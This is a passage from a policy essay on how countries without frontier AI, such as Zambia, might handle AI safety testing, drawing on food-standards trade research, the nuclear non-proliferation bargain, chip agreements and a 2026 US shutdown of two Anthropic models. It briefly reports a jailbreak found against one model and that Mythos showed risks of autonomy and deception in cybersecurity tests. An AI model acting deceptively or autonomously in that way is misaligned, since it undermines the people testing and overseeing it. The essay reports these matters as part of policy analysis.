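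Relying on another country's results is the only one of the four options that Zambia could start almost immediately. Mutual recognition of tests can cover the evidence alone or also the verdict. If Zambia recognises a British test report as evidence, it accepts, for example, that a model failed to break into a simulated power station in 40 attempts. Recognising the verdict would also mean accepting that the model is safe enough for Zambia's grid, even though the British testers may never have considered that grid.

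Relying on foreign certificates could leave Zambia dependent on the countries that issue them. Its officials would get no practice in testing, so they would struggle to spot a bad certificate or argue for a better standard. The issuing government might also be lenient with its own companies. Cai and Guan (2026) argue in *The Differentiated Global South* that real inclusion means being able to evaluate models and regulate what the government buys, which is much harder to provide than a place on a list of signatories. The language studies support them, because a certificate issued in good faith but based on English tests could still be wrong about how a model behaves in Bemba.

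But repeating every test would waste scarce testers' time. If ten countries each assigned four people for three months to the same English-language hacking test, they would use 120 months of work. If one country did the test in 12 months of work and the other nine each spent two on local checks, the total would be 30, and the ten countries would learn more. Some tests are still worth repeating, because an error in a test that nobody repeats would spread to every country that relied on it. In the second joint exercise, Australia and Japan reran tests in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether a different computing setup changed the results.

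Zambia should therefore recognise foreign evidence on dangers that are much the same everywhere, such as help with making weapons, but decide for itself whether to use a product. It should run its own tests, or share the testing with neighbours, where language, equipment or local customs could change the results. The agreement should give Zambia the full test report and the right to repeat a sample of the tests. Recognition should end when the developer changes the model enough to make the old results unreliable.

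Recognition also has to work in both directions. If Kenya finds that a model gives harmful answers in Kiswahili, Britain should have to consider that finding before renewing the model's certificate. Some of Dias's interviewees wanted international standards to focus on testers' expertise and openness instead of prescribing particular methods, which would make it easier for other countries to accept local tests. Cai and Guan recommend mutual recognition of testing tools and of regional *sandboxes* (supervised trials of new products). Developing countries could then rely on one another's work as well as on certificates from frontier states.

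## Whether safety standards help or hold back development

Testing takes money and skilled people that a poor country could use elsewhere, so it matters whether safety rules leave the country better off. In *Standards as Barriers and Catalysts for Trade and Poverty Reduction*, Maertens and Swinnen (2006) describe two opposing claims from trade research. One is that rich countries' standards reduce poor countries' exports and leave most of the gains to large companies and farms. The other is that standards promote growth, because they lead producers to improve their goods and give distant buyers a reason to trust them. The best evidence on both claims comes from the food trade.

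### A prediction about African groundnuts

Aflatoxins are poisons that moulds produce in crops such as groundnuts (peanuts) and maize, and some of them cause cancer. Nobody can remove them completely, so governments set maximum levels. European countries each set their own limit for the most toxic kind in edible groundnuts, ranging from 1 to 25 parts per billion, until the European Union replaced these with a single limit of 2 in April 2002. The equivalent limit in the Codex Alimentarius, the international food standards that governments agree through two UN agencies, is about 10.

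In *A race to the top?*, a World Bank study, Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh (2001) used trade between 15 European and nine African countries from 1989 to 1998 to predict the effect of the new limit before it began. They predicted that, compared with the international standard, the EU's rules would cut African exports of cereals, nuts and dried fruit to Europe by 64%, or $670 million. The rules would prevent about 1.4 deaths per billion people a year, or about one death every two years among roughly 380 million Europeans.

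The prediction came from a *gravity model*, which assumes that two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart. A simplified version for groundnuts is

ln(trade) = *a* + *b* × ln(limit) + *c* × ln(importer's GDP) + *d* × ln(exporter's supply) + *e* × ln(distance).

The effect of a tighter limit on trade depends on *b*, the percentage by which trade falls when the limit is tightened by 1%. *What price precaution?* (Otsuki and Wilson, 2001) found a *b* of 1.1 for edible groundnuts, so a limit that is 10% tighter reduces trade in them by about 11%.

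Their data had a serious weakness. They knew each country's limit from a single survey and had to assume that it stayed the same for ten years. If a country with a strict limit bought few African groundnuts because its traders had always bought American ones, the model would wrongly count the low imports as an effect of the limit. Researchers usually fix this by giving each importing country its own constant, which absorbs any permanent feature of that country. But if a country's limit never changes, the constant absorbs the effect of the limit too.

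Xiong and Beghin (2010), in *Aflatoxin Redux*, solved this problem by using later data, up to 2006, to compare the same countries before and after the limits changed. The table shows their estimates of *b* from their simplest method. A positive number means that a tighter limit goes with less trade, and *p* is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the limit had no effect.

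| Product | Without importer constants | With importer constants |
|---|---|---|
| Edible groundnuts | 0.98 (*p* < 0.001) | −0.59 (*p* = 0.08) |
| Groundnut oil | 0.90 (*p* < 0.001) | 1.34 (*p* = 0.10) |
| Shelled groundnuts for processing | 0.28 (*p* = 0.09) | 0.14 (*p* = 0.55) |

Xiong and Beghin came close to the earlier result for edible groundnuts when they left out the constants, but found no statistically significant effect for any product when they included them. They also used a second method that accounted for whether countries traded at all, because 88% of the possible flows of edible groundnuts were zero, and again found no significant effect. With two other methods, tighter limits were associated with more trade in edible groundnuts but less in oil. The published version, *Does European aflatoxin regulation hurt groundnut exporters from Africa?* (Xiong and Beghin, 2012), kept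 the conclusion that there was no evidence of significant harm.

The large predicted loss therefore looks wrong for groundnuts, although the estimates for oil are too uncertain to rule out a substantial effect. Xiong and Beghin think the main obstacle was that African countries produced too few groundnuts fit for export. Some African food shipments broke even the looser Codex limits, so the stricter European limits made no difference to them. But Xiong and Beghin measured a country's supply mainly by its total exports. If the EU's limit led farmers to stop growing for export, this measure would miss some of the damage. Xiong and Beghin knew of this problem and also built a second measure from food supply data.

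Both teams studied exports, but Africans also eat the groundnuts they grow. PACA (2015), an African partnership for controlling aflatoxins, links these toxins to liver cancer, especially in people who also have hepatitis B, and possibly to stunted growth in children. A limit that did little for Europeans could do much more good in Africa if governments there were able to enforce it.

### Beans from Senegal

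Senegal's exports of fruit and vegetables grew from 2,700 tonnes in 1991 to 16,000 in 2005, nearly all of them to the EU, while European rules on pesticide residues, hygiene and tracing became much stricter. Maertens and Swinnen studied how these changes affected rural incomes in *Trade, Standards and Poverty* (2007). They interviewed nine of the 20 exporting companies around Dakar and surveyed 300 farming households in 23 villages.

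They estimated that vegetable exports had reduced poverty in the area by 14 percentage points. The share of households taking part in export production rose from less than 10% in 1991 to 40% in 2005. But large exporters wanted tighter control over quality, so they bought less from small farmers and grew more on their own estates. Between 2000 and 2005, the share of households growing beans under contract fell from 23% to 10%, while more people found paid work on the estates. The poorest gained more from these jobs than from contract farming, which usually required land.

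Smaller exporters did worse. The number of companies exporting French beans fell from 27 to 20 in three years, and the three largest increased their market share from less than half to two-thirds.

This is strong evidence that an export industry can grow under strict standards and still help the poor, but weaker evidence that the standards caused the growth. The 14 points are the estimated effect of exporting, and nobody knows how much Senegal would have exported under looser rules. Only one of the nine companies had certification under the main private standard when Maertens and Swinnen interviewed them. A later study, *Private Standards, Trade and Poverty* (Colen, Maertens and Swinnen, 2012), found that certification itself raised daily wages and lengthened employment but did not make contracts more secure.

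### Barriers for some, spurs for others

In *Standards and agro-food exports from developing countries*, Jaffee and Henson describe two separate complaints that developing countries have about food standards. These countries may lack the technical and administrative capacity to comply, or importers may apply the rules unfairly. Money and training can fix the first problem but not the second. In *Understanding Developing Country Strategic Responses to the Enhancement of Food Safety Standards*, a later review and set of case studies, Henson and Jaffee (2008) concluded that the same kind of standard could be a barrier to some exporters and a competitive advantage to others, depending on the product, the country, the standard and even the firm.

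Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who adopted the standard. The World Bank's *Leveraging Standards for Development Outcomes* brings together 28 studies of firms that adopted standards themselves. All 12 results on sales growth were positive. Of the six results on exports, four were positive and two were not significant. These results somewhat overstate the benefits of standards, because better firms are more likely to adopt them. New rules introduced by importing countries generally reduce developing countries' exports, unless the importers use international standards or recognise one another's standards.

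Duplication is part of the reason. One textile manufacturer in Pakistan spends about $5,000 a year on each of 15 sustainability standards, or $75,000 in total, though many of them have similar requirements. A shortage of local auditors also raises costs. Ethiopia has fewer than 100 auditors for the standards of the International Organization for Standardization, compared with more than 12,000 in Germany.

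### What the WTO agreement promises

The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, in force since 1995, is meant to prevent unfair rules. A government may protect its people more strictly than Codex recommends, but it needs a scientific justification. It must also accept an exporting country's different methods if that country shows that they give the same protection.

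The promises made specifically to developing countries are weaker. Members must take account of developing countries' special needs, and should give them longer to comply with new measures where the chosen level of protection allows it. If a rule would require a developing country to make substantial investments, the importing country "shall consider" providing technical help, so it can decide against helping without breaking its promise.

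The WTO's customs agreement goes further by letting a country postpone a reform until it has the capacity to carry it out. Food safety rules cannot work quite like that, because contaminated groundnuts are just as poisonous when the exporter is poor, and a faulty AI system sold to a hospital is likewise just as dangerous.

Two funds provide some of the missing help. The Standards and Trade Development Facility, a partnership of the WTO, the World Bank and three other international bodies, coordinates donors and gives grants of up to about $1 million for projects that improve food safety and animal and plant health. The Codex Trust Fund began in 2003, helping officials from poorer countries attend the meetings where Codex, the international food standards body, sets its standards. Since 2016 it has concentrated on multi-year projects that strengthen countries' own work on Codex.

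These grants are useful but small. The World Bank cites a study in which exporters paid an average of about $425,000 each in fixed costs to comply with foreign technical rules. A $1 million grant would cover those costs for about two firms, so it makes more sense to spend it on something many firms can share, such as a laboratory or a training programme. An AI fund of similar size should do the same.

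### The argument that AI safety enables innovation

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) make a version of the catalyst claim for AI in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, a Brookings Institution commentary. They argue that lasting innovation depends on safety and security. Their main points are that attention to local risks prevents expensive failures, that trust encourages people to adopt technology and foreigners to invest, and that taking part in governance helps countries protect their interests.

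Their example of an expensive failure is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never produced electricity. The example is a good argument for checking safety before building, but it is little help in deciding how much checking to do. Few AI purchases are as large or as hard to reverse.

Wiaterek and colleagues use M-PESA, the Kenyan service that lets people send money by phone, as their example of trust. They credit its institutional backing and strong security with reassuring users. People who want light regulation can also cite M-PESA, since Kenya's central bank let it start in 2007, several years before the country had a dedicated law on payment systems. M-PESA may show the value of a safe product and an attentive regulator without showing that formal certification would have helped.

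Wiaterek and colleagues also say that public trust in AI is already high in developing countries. If so, more assurance may not increase adoption much. Its main benefit would be to make that trust more justified, by keeping bad products away from people who would otherwise use them.

The cost of doing nothing is harder to establish than they suggest. They report that cybercrime cost African nations 10% of their GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021, but Africa's GDP that year was about $2.7 trillion, so $4.12 billion is closer to 0.15%. They describe a ransomware attack that hit more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies in 2022 and cost around 2.4% of GDP. The attack is a strong reason to invest in computer security, but testing imported AI models would not have stopped it.

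Wiaterek and colleagues give no measurements of how AI assurance affects adoption, investment, government purchasing or local firms, so their case rests on analogy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) says AI's harms in developing countries are under-documented. It proposes that those countries lead a review of the benefits and risks of AI already in use.

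Governments could also produce better evidence themselves. Zambia might introduce pre-purchase testing of AI tools in a randomly chosen half of its hospitals, then compare the two halves on how many hospitals adopted the tools, how long they waited for them, how often the tools failed and whether local suppliers won contracts. If the hospitals with testing had fewer failures and adopted almost as many tools, that would support testing much more strongly than any analogy could.

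### Selling AI and buying it

Studies of exports are mainly relevant to countries that sell AI. Suppose a company in Lusaka adapts an American model to Bemba and Nyanja and wants to sell it to clinics in Malawi. The clinics cannot easily judge its quality, so the company might win a contract if it has a certificate they trust. The World Bank finds that firms in low- and middle-income countries gain the most sales from certification.

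The groundnut and bean studies also suggest two limits to this benefit. First, a certificate is worth little to a country with nothing to sell, and many countries that hope to export AI are short of computing power, engineers and customers. Second, the growth of large companies was tolerable in Senegal because people who lost farming contracts could find work on nearby estates. If the cost of certification drove small Zambian software companies out of business, the new jobs might be in California rather than nearby.

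Most states without frontier AI will buy far more AI than they sell. For them, better safety means fewer failures in hospitals, banks and power stations, but also delays, higher costs and products that never reach them, none of which export figures measure.

Evidence from within importing countries is mixed. The World Bank reports that one country rejected 12,500 tonnes of food-aid flour because it contained a few dead insects, a level international norms allow. The loss was equivalent to 3.4 million school meals. In Indonesia, rules on imported inputs made it harder for exporters to expand when demand rose. An AI rule could similarly hurt an importing country's own companies if it kept them from using a foreign model that their competitors had.

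Health care comes closer to the benefits a buyer would want. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* credits hospital childbirth checklists with reducing maternal deaths in India by nearly 47%. But the BetterBirth trial, which randomly assigned a similar checklist and coaching among 120 health facilities in Uttar Pradesh, found no significant reduction in deaths or serious complications, even though birth attendants followed more of the recommended steps. Because following a safety procedure does not always make patients safer, an AI regime should measure both compliance and outcomes.

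A buyer can work out roughly when a test is worth having. It helps if

chance of a serious fault × chance that the test finds it × loss avoided > cost of the test + months of delay × monthly benefit of the product.

The delay caused by a safety test can matter more than the tester's fee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital system would bring Zambia $50,000 in benefits a month but has a 10% chance of a fault that would cost $2 million. A test that would find half of such faults is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $2 million = $100,000. If the test costs $40,000 and takes one month, the total cost is $90,000 and Zambia gains. If it takes two months, the total is $140,000 and Zambia loses.

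Relying on a British report might cost only $10,000 plus half a month's delay, or $35,000 in total. But if the British tests were all in English and found only one in ten of the faults that would appear in Zambia, the report would be worth just $20,000, less than it cost. A cheap foreign certificate can be a worse bargain than a more expensive local test. Even a slow test would easily justify the delay for a power grid, where a fault might cost $200 million.

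### When an assurance provision should promote development

The first condition is that the danger must be serious enough to justify a compulsory test. The World Bank would reserve mandatory standards for critical public interests such as health and safety, and considers them especially useful where harm would be irreversible. A government could require evidence for software that sets drug doses but let a tourist office choose its own chatbot. If it required the same evidence for both, the tourist office would probably not use a chatbot at all.

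The standard should also suit what the country can enforce now, with a plan to tighten it later. China did this with its "barefoot doctors". From 1965 it gave villagers basic medical training instead of waiting for a fully qualified doctor in every village, and in 1984 it began requiring them to pass professional tests. An AI regime that phased in its tests should also give the regulator a deadline for completing each one, because a year's wait for an inspector would delay the benefits just as a ban would.

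Small local firms need protection from costs that large firms can easily absorb. In East Africa, audits for voluntary sustainability standards cost small coffee and cocoa businesses between $2,000 and $15,000, according to the World Bank. A $15,000 audit would take 15% of a start-up's revenue if it brought in $100,000, but only 0.15% for a company with revenue of $10 million. A public fund could pay most of the start-up's fee. Alternatively, one audit of the underlying model could cover every local company that builds on it, so that each would need to test only its own changes.

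It matters who writes the rules and who earns money from them. According to the World Bank, cement standards in Nigeria limited competition and benefited the dominant producer, Dangote. A large AI company could gain in the same way from a standard that only it could meet. Regulators can also have bad incentives. In lower-middle-income countries, testing and certification can provide nearly 40% of the income of national standards bodies, many of which also help set compulsory rules. An AI institute that relied on test fees would have a reason to demand unnecessary tests, so governments or donors should pay its basic costs.

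The provision must also open foreign markets to countries that sell AI. If Malawi, Kenya and Britain each required its own audit of the Lusaka company's product, the company's certification costs would multiply, as they did for the textile manufacturer in Pakistan. Mutual recognition of tests would avoid most of this cost.

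## Access to AI in return for safety commitments

For countries that mainly buy AI, reliable access to foreign models and chips may matter more than certificates for their own products. A safety regime could promise this access to countries that accept its rules. Governments made a similar bargain over nuclear energy in 1968, but it has had lasting problems. Some countries used civilian help to build weapons, and many others thought they got too little.

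### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, the treaty offers them negotiations on disarmament and, under Article IV, access to civilian technology.

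Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy for every member that keeps its commitments not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons. Members also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas. The article doesn't specify how much must be shared or which members must supply it, so a country that cannot get a reactor may feel cheated even though no particular member was obliged to provide one.

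Some of the help comes through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, and much of it has little to do with electricity. The agency trains radiotherapy staff and helps farmers control pests. In the 1990s it helped Zanzibar eliminate the tsetse fly by releasing males sterilised with radiation.

The IAEA pays for inspections from its regular budget, to which members must contribute according to a fixed scale. Technical cooperation depends mainly on a separate fund, for which the agency suggests a share for each member but contributions are voluntary. In the early 2020s the fund's target was about €90 million a year for roughly 150 countries and territories, or about €600,000 each. Developing countries have long asked for funding that is "sufficient, assured and predictable".

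Countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty also complain about export restrictions. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of sensitive equipment such as uranium enrichment plants. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restrictions, although India had never joined the treaty. India therefore gained much of the civilian trade that treaty members had given up nuclear weapons to get. An AI regime would lose its members' trust in the same way if a frontier state sold its best models to a favoured country that had accepted none of the rules.

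### Whether civilian help led to weapons

*Spreading Temptation*, a 2009 article by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. Even help that seems harmless, such as training scientists, raised the risk.

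Other researchers disagree about which kinds of nuclear help matter. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) emphasises sensitive assistance, such as bomb designs and enrichment technology. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) accepts that a civilian programme makes a country more able to build weapons, but argues that it also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

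In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that the IAEA's own technical cooperation projects on the nuclear fuel cycle were a significant factor in countries' decisions since 1972 to seek nuclear weapons. The fuel cycle runs from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, and some of its steps are also used to make material for a bomb.

Few countries have sought nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can determine results like these. A government that already wants a bomb also has a reason to ask for this kind of help, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The studies justify caution about fuel-cycle technology, but they are a weak argument against helping a country treat cancer.

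For AI, the nearest equivalents to fuel-cycle technology are large numbers of chips and the methods for training frontier models, because a country can use them to build systems the supplier never approved. A diagnostic tool that runs on a developer's servers is closer to the cancer ward. General-purpose models are harder to classify, since the same model may help a power company find flaws in its software and help a criminal exploit them.

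### What frontier states could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that frontier states and companies could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Nur Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) divides benefit sharing into redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Because this second division includes safety, a country that helped stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would be carrying out the bargain as much as one that sent money.

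The table applies these options to a country like Zambia and adds whether the provider could take the benefit back.

| What the country gets | Value | Risk of misuse | Feasibility | Can the provider take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High, if it has engineers and electricity | High for large clusters, low for small ones | Low, because chips are scarce and frontier states guard them | Not easily |
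| Computing time in the cloud | Similar, without the cost of a data centre | Lower, because the provider can monitor use | Moderate | Yes |
| Training for engineers and testers | Slow to arrive but lasting, unless they emigrate | Low | High | No |
| Use of a model on the developer's servers | Immediate | Moderate, with monitoring and filters | High | Yes, overnight |
| An open-weight model to download | High, if it has computers to run the model | High for the most capable models | Depends on developers' willingness to release them | No |
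| Money | Flexible | Low | Low, because donors have to agree to pay | Only future payments |

None of these is worth much alone. A country can't use chips without engineers, and a clinic can't use a free model without an internet connection. Dennis and colleagues report that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and that only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Price also limits access. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries.

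Market forces may solve part of the problem, since the price of a given level of capability has been falling quickly and companies want customers everywhere. If so, subsidising subscriptions would waste money that could go to electricity, internet connections or testers' salaries.

Benefit sharing could also affect the race between frontier developers. A country that expects a share of the gains has less reason to build a risky frontier model of its own. But sharing the technology itself could bring a lagging country close enough to the lead that it joins the race. Dennis and colleagues cite modelling work in which some forms of sharing have this effect. Sharing money and finished applications carries less of this risk than sharing chips and training methods.

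They advise starting immediately with low-risk projects, such as digital infrastructure and AI applications for health or farming. This makes sense as development policy, but it is hard to reserve such help for members of a safety regime, since few donors would want to refuse a clinic because its government had not joined. Advanced chips and the newest models are easier to reserve for members, so most proposals for a bargain focus on them.

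### Chips in exchange for safety rules

*Chips for Peace*, a 2024 paper by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, proposes a coalition led by the United States. Members would commit to regulating their own frontier developers, sharing the benefits of safe AI with one another, and working together to keep non-member countries from undermining these efforts, partly by controlling chips. The proposal is named after Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

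*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. An international agency would certify countries' regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips. This is close to the export ban Trager and colleagues proposed, but covers only chips.

Belfield would build the agreement in stages. Each advanced chip would first get a unique identity and an entry in a registry. Auditors would then follow chips from owner to owner and check a random sample, and chips made later might contain features that help with verification. The agreement would not make imports depend on a country's compliance with the agency's safeguards until after these steps.

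Controlling AI chips should be easier than controlling nuclear equipment in at least one way, because their production depends on fewer companies. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each type of dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A few governments could therefore enforce the rule, but they could also abuse it, because a country they refused could not buy the chips elsewhere.

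The threshold would matter a great deal to Zambia. Belfield estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of chips, whereas a hospital or a team of testers might need eight. The rules could therefore exempt ordinary uses with a simple chip limit, perhaps the 1,000 chips at which Trager and colleagues would begin licensing data centres.

As in Trager and colleagues' plan, a certificate would not entitle a country to chips. Article IV has the same gap. A chip agreement could fill this gap by requiring the exporting government to approve a certified country's order within 60 days unless it gave a specific safety reason for refusing.

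The existing club for AI supply chains is about security. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration under Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on chips and minerals. According to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), the declaration aims to protect sensitive technology and reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers. Neither aim requires a country to test AI models.

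### The withdrawal of June 2026

In June 2026, foreign users lost access to two American AI models without warning. One, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and the company offered it only to selected organisations. About 150 of them, in more than fifteen countries, had access so that they could protect infrastructure such as power, water and health services, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. The other, Claude Fable 5, was a general-purpose version with more safeguards that had become widely available that week.

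On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export controls. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its older models stayed available.

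*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the order to a report from an Amazon researcher who had found a jailbreak for Fable. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The letter gave no details of the danger.

Britain's experience is particularly discouraging for a country considering trading safety work for access. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before release, yet Britain lost access to the model along with everyone else. Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

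Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let a list of American companies and government agencies use Mythos again. Other users had to wait until the department lifted the order, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic made these promises to the US government, and foreign customers got no assurance that another shutdown would not happen. The department kept the power to reimpose the restrictions.

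The models were offline while allied leaders were meeting at the G7 summit in France. President Emmanuel Macron warned that France would not buy models that somebody could switch off overnight. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed nobody but told Fortune (2026) and other reporters that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted close coordination with Washington because the technology's potential "should be available for all countries", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

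The leaders discussed a scheme under which "trusted partners", either countries or companies, could keep using advanced American models. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that Macron expected progress within weeks. The summit ended without a deal, but an American trusted partner programme now gives some companies early access to new models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about how that programme works. A scheme like this might protect France or Japan, but it would do little for Zambia unless the criteria were public and a small country could meet them.

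The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* treats the shutdown as the arrival of a long-feared "kill switch". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published the view that the shutdown was a disputed safety measure carried out with the wrong legal tool, and that Americans lost the models too. The second account fits the first two weeks better. But foreign users are not much safer under either account, because a hospital that loses its software suffers the same harm whether or not the government meant to cause it.

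Access for testing has been just as fragile, and even Britain's testers depended on Washington's permission. In October, the Trump administration dropped a request that American developers not show unreleased models to Britain's institute, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

### A promise that binds the provider

Dennis and colleagues warned in 2025 that frontier states could go back on promises to share AI, leaving countries that had planned around those promises worse off than before. The earlier condition for joining a regime, *M* + *A* > *C* + *D* (market access and assistance against compliance and forgone development), can include this danger. Suppose that the assistance is access to a model, that the provider keeps its promise with probability *q*, and that a sudden withdrawal costs the country *L*. The assistance is then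 worth

*q* × *A* − (1 − *q*) × *L*.

Under the better offer, *M* and *A* were each worth 4 points and the costs came to 7, so the country joined. If there is a 10% chance of withdrawal and *L* is 10, the assistance is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6. The total benefit falls to 6.6, so the country stays out. With these invented numbers, it should join only if it is at least 93% sure that the provider will keep its word.

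A provider cannot promise never to withdraw a model, because a safety regime has to be able to take a dangerous system off the market. When Anthropic objected to the June order, it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by law. The agreement should therefore control how a withdrawal happens. It might require the provider's government to give written reasons, treat foreign and domestic users alike if the danger is the same, and let outside experts review the decision within ten days. The June order would have failed the first condition, and the early return of Mythos to American organisations would probably have failed the second.

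The agreement could also reduce *L*. Developers could keep an earlier model running for hospitals and power companies, since a safety problem in a new model need not affect the old one. Buyers could insist on software that works with models from more than one company.

The IAEA has a similar backup for reactor fuel, a reserve of low-enriched uranium that it has held in Kazakhstan since 2019. A country can buy from the reserve if its normal supply breaks down, it cannot get fuel on the market, and it has accepted full safeguards. Developers could likewise deposit an older model with an international body, which would run it for member countries if their access were cut off. The body would need its own computers in a country other than the provider's, and the provider's government would have to give up in advance any right to block the older model. Frontier states might accept this for a model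 whose risks they already understood, but would be unlikely to accept it for the newest one.

### Open models and shared development

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. No foreign government can switch off a copy already running in Lusaka, and a Zambian company can adapt it to Bemba without asking the developer. Dennis and colleagues note that India has made applications based on open models central to its national AI programme.

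Export controls would also struggle to stop the spread of open models. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares open models with strong encryption, which the United States tried to restrict in the 1990s but failed because the software was freely available around the world. The comparison is weaker for the largest models because they usually need a data centre to run, which also limits how much a poor country can do with these models.

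Open models are dependable because developers cannot recall them after release, but this also makes them dangerous. If a model turns out to help people make biological weapons, users can keep running it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can make them install a safer version. An importing country shares this risk and may be less able to deal with an attack.

For most purposes, a government could use open models that testers have found safe to release, and negotiate access only to the few systems that are too dangerous to publish. This would make the bargain smaller and the threat of withdrawing access less serious. It would also give countries less reason to accept safety rules, because they can download a model without promising anything.

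Countries could instead build a frontier model together. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, proposes this for Sweden and other middle-sized economies. Members would share computing power, energy, staff and data. In return they would have guaranteed access to the model and a say in its training, which customers do not get. The behaviour of Mythos shows why that say is needed. In July, a few weeks after Europe regained access to Mythos, researchers found that it behaved alarmingly in cybersecurity tests. Britain's AI Security Institute said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly without specific prompting.

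Until recently, training a frontier model required a huge number of chips in one place. *Distributed training* lets data centres in several countries work on the same model, but nobody has demonstrated the newer techniques at the scale of the largest models. The countries would also still need enough chips between them, and Europe has only about a tenth of the United States' computing power for AI.

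If distributed training works at that scale, it will undermine chip agreements. Belfield's plan relies on frontier training being large, expensive and easy to see, and Belfield accepts that advances in distributed training would weaken the case for the plan. A method that lets Sweden and its partners train a model across ten ordinary data centres would also let others train one in secret.

Another developer at the frontier could also intensify the race. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect a partnership of democracies to face less commercial pressure than private companies, though they accept that this would not automatically make it cautious. The partnership should have to follow the same safety rules as any company.

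Zambia could not pay for an equal share in such a project, and if it could not join, it would not get the access that members receive. A shared pool of computing power would be more realistic. Dennis and colleagues compare the idea to CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members jointly fund machines that none could afford alone. Southern African countries could use a pool to adapt and test existing models, which takes far less computing than training a new one.

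### Paying for it

In 2024 governments asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to propose "innovative voluntary financing options" for building AI capacity in developing countries. In his 2025 report, he supported a global fund for AI. In New Delhi in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion to pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and what he called inclusive ecosystems (News, *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations*, 2026).

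If $3 billion were divided equally among 130 developing countries over five years, each would receive about $4.6 million a year. That would pay for a small testing institute in each country but leave little for computers. It would cover only a small part of the cost of a frontier model. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that a single training run may need $1 billion worth of computing by 2027.

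The fund was still a proposal when Guterres spoke in Barbados in November. Governments and foundations have made smaller pledges elsewhere. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million to AI for development in Africa, and in 2024 an American-led partnership pledged $100 million for developing countries. Together these pledges total about $200 million, or 7% of the UN target.

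Guterres called the target less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. This is true only of the largest companies, but the sum is small compared with the industry's wealth. In June, investors valued Anthropic at almost $1 trillion, so 0.3% of its shares would have been worth nearly $3 billion. Dennis and colleagues discuss a fund that would own shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends, so its income would grow with the industry. However, young companies rarely pay dividends, and the fund would have to buy the shares or persuade the companies to donate them.

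They also discuss the Windfall Clause, under which developers promise in advance to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold. Some companies may agree to this because it costs them little up front. But the clause would pay nothing until profits passed the threshold, and Zambia would need to hire testers long before then.

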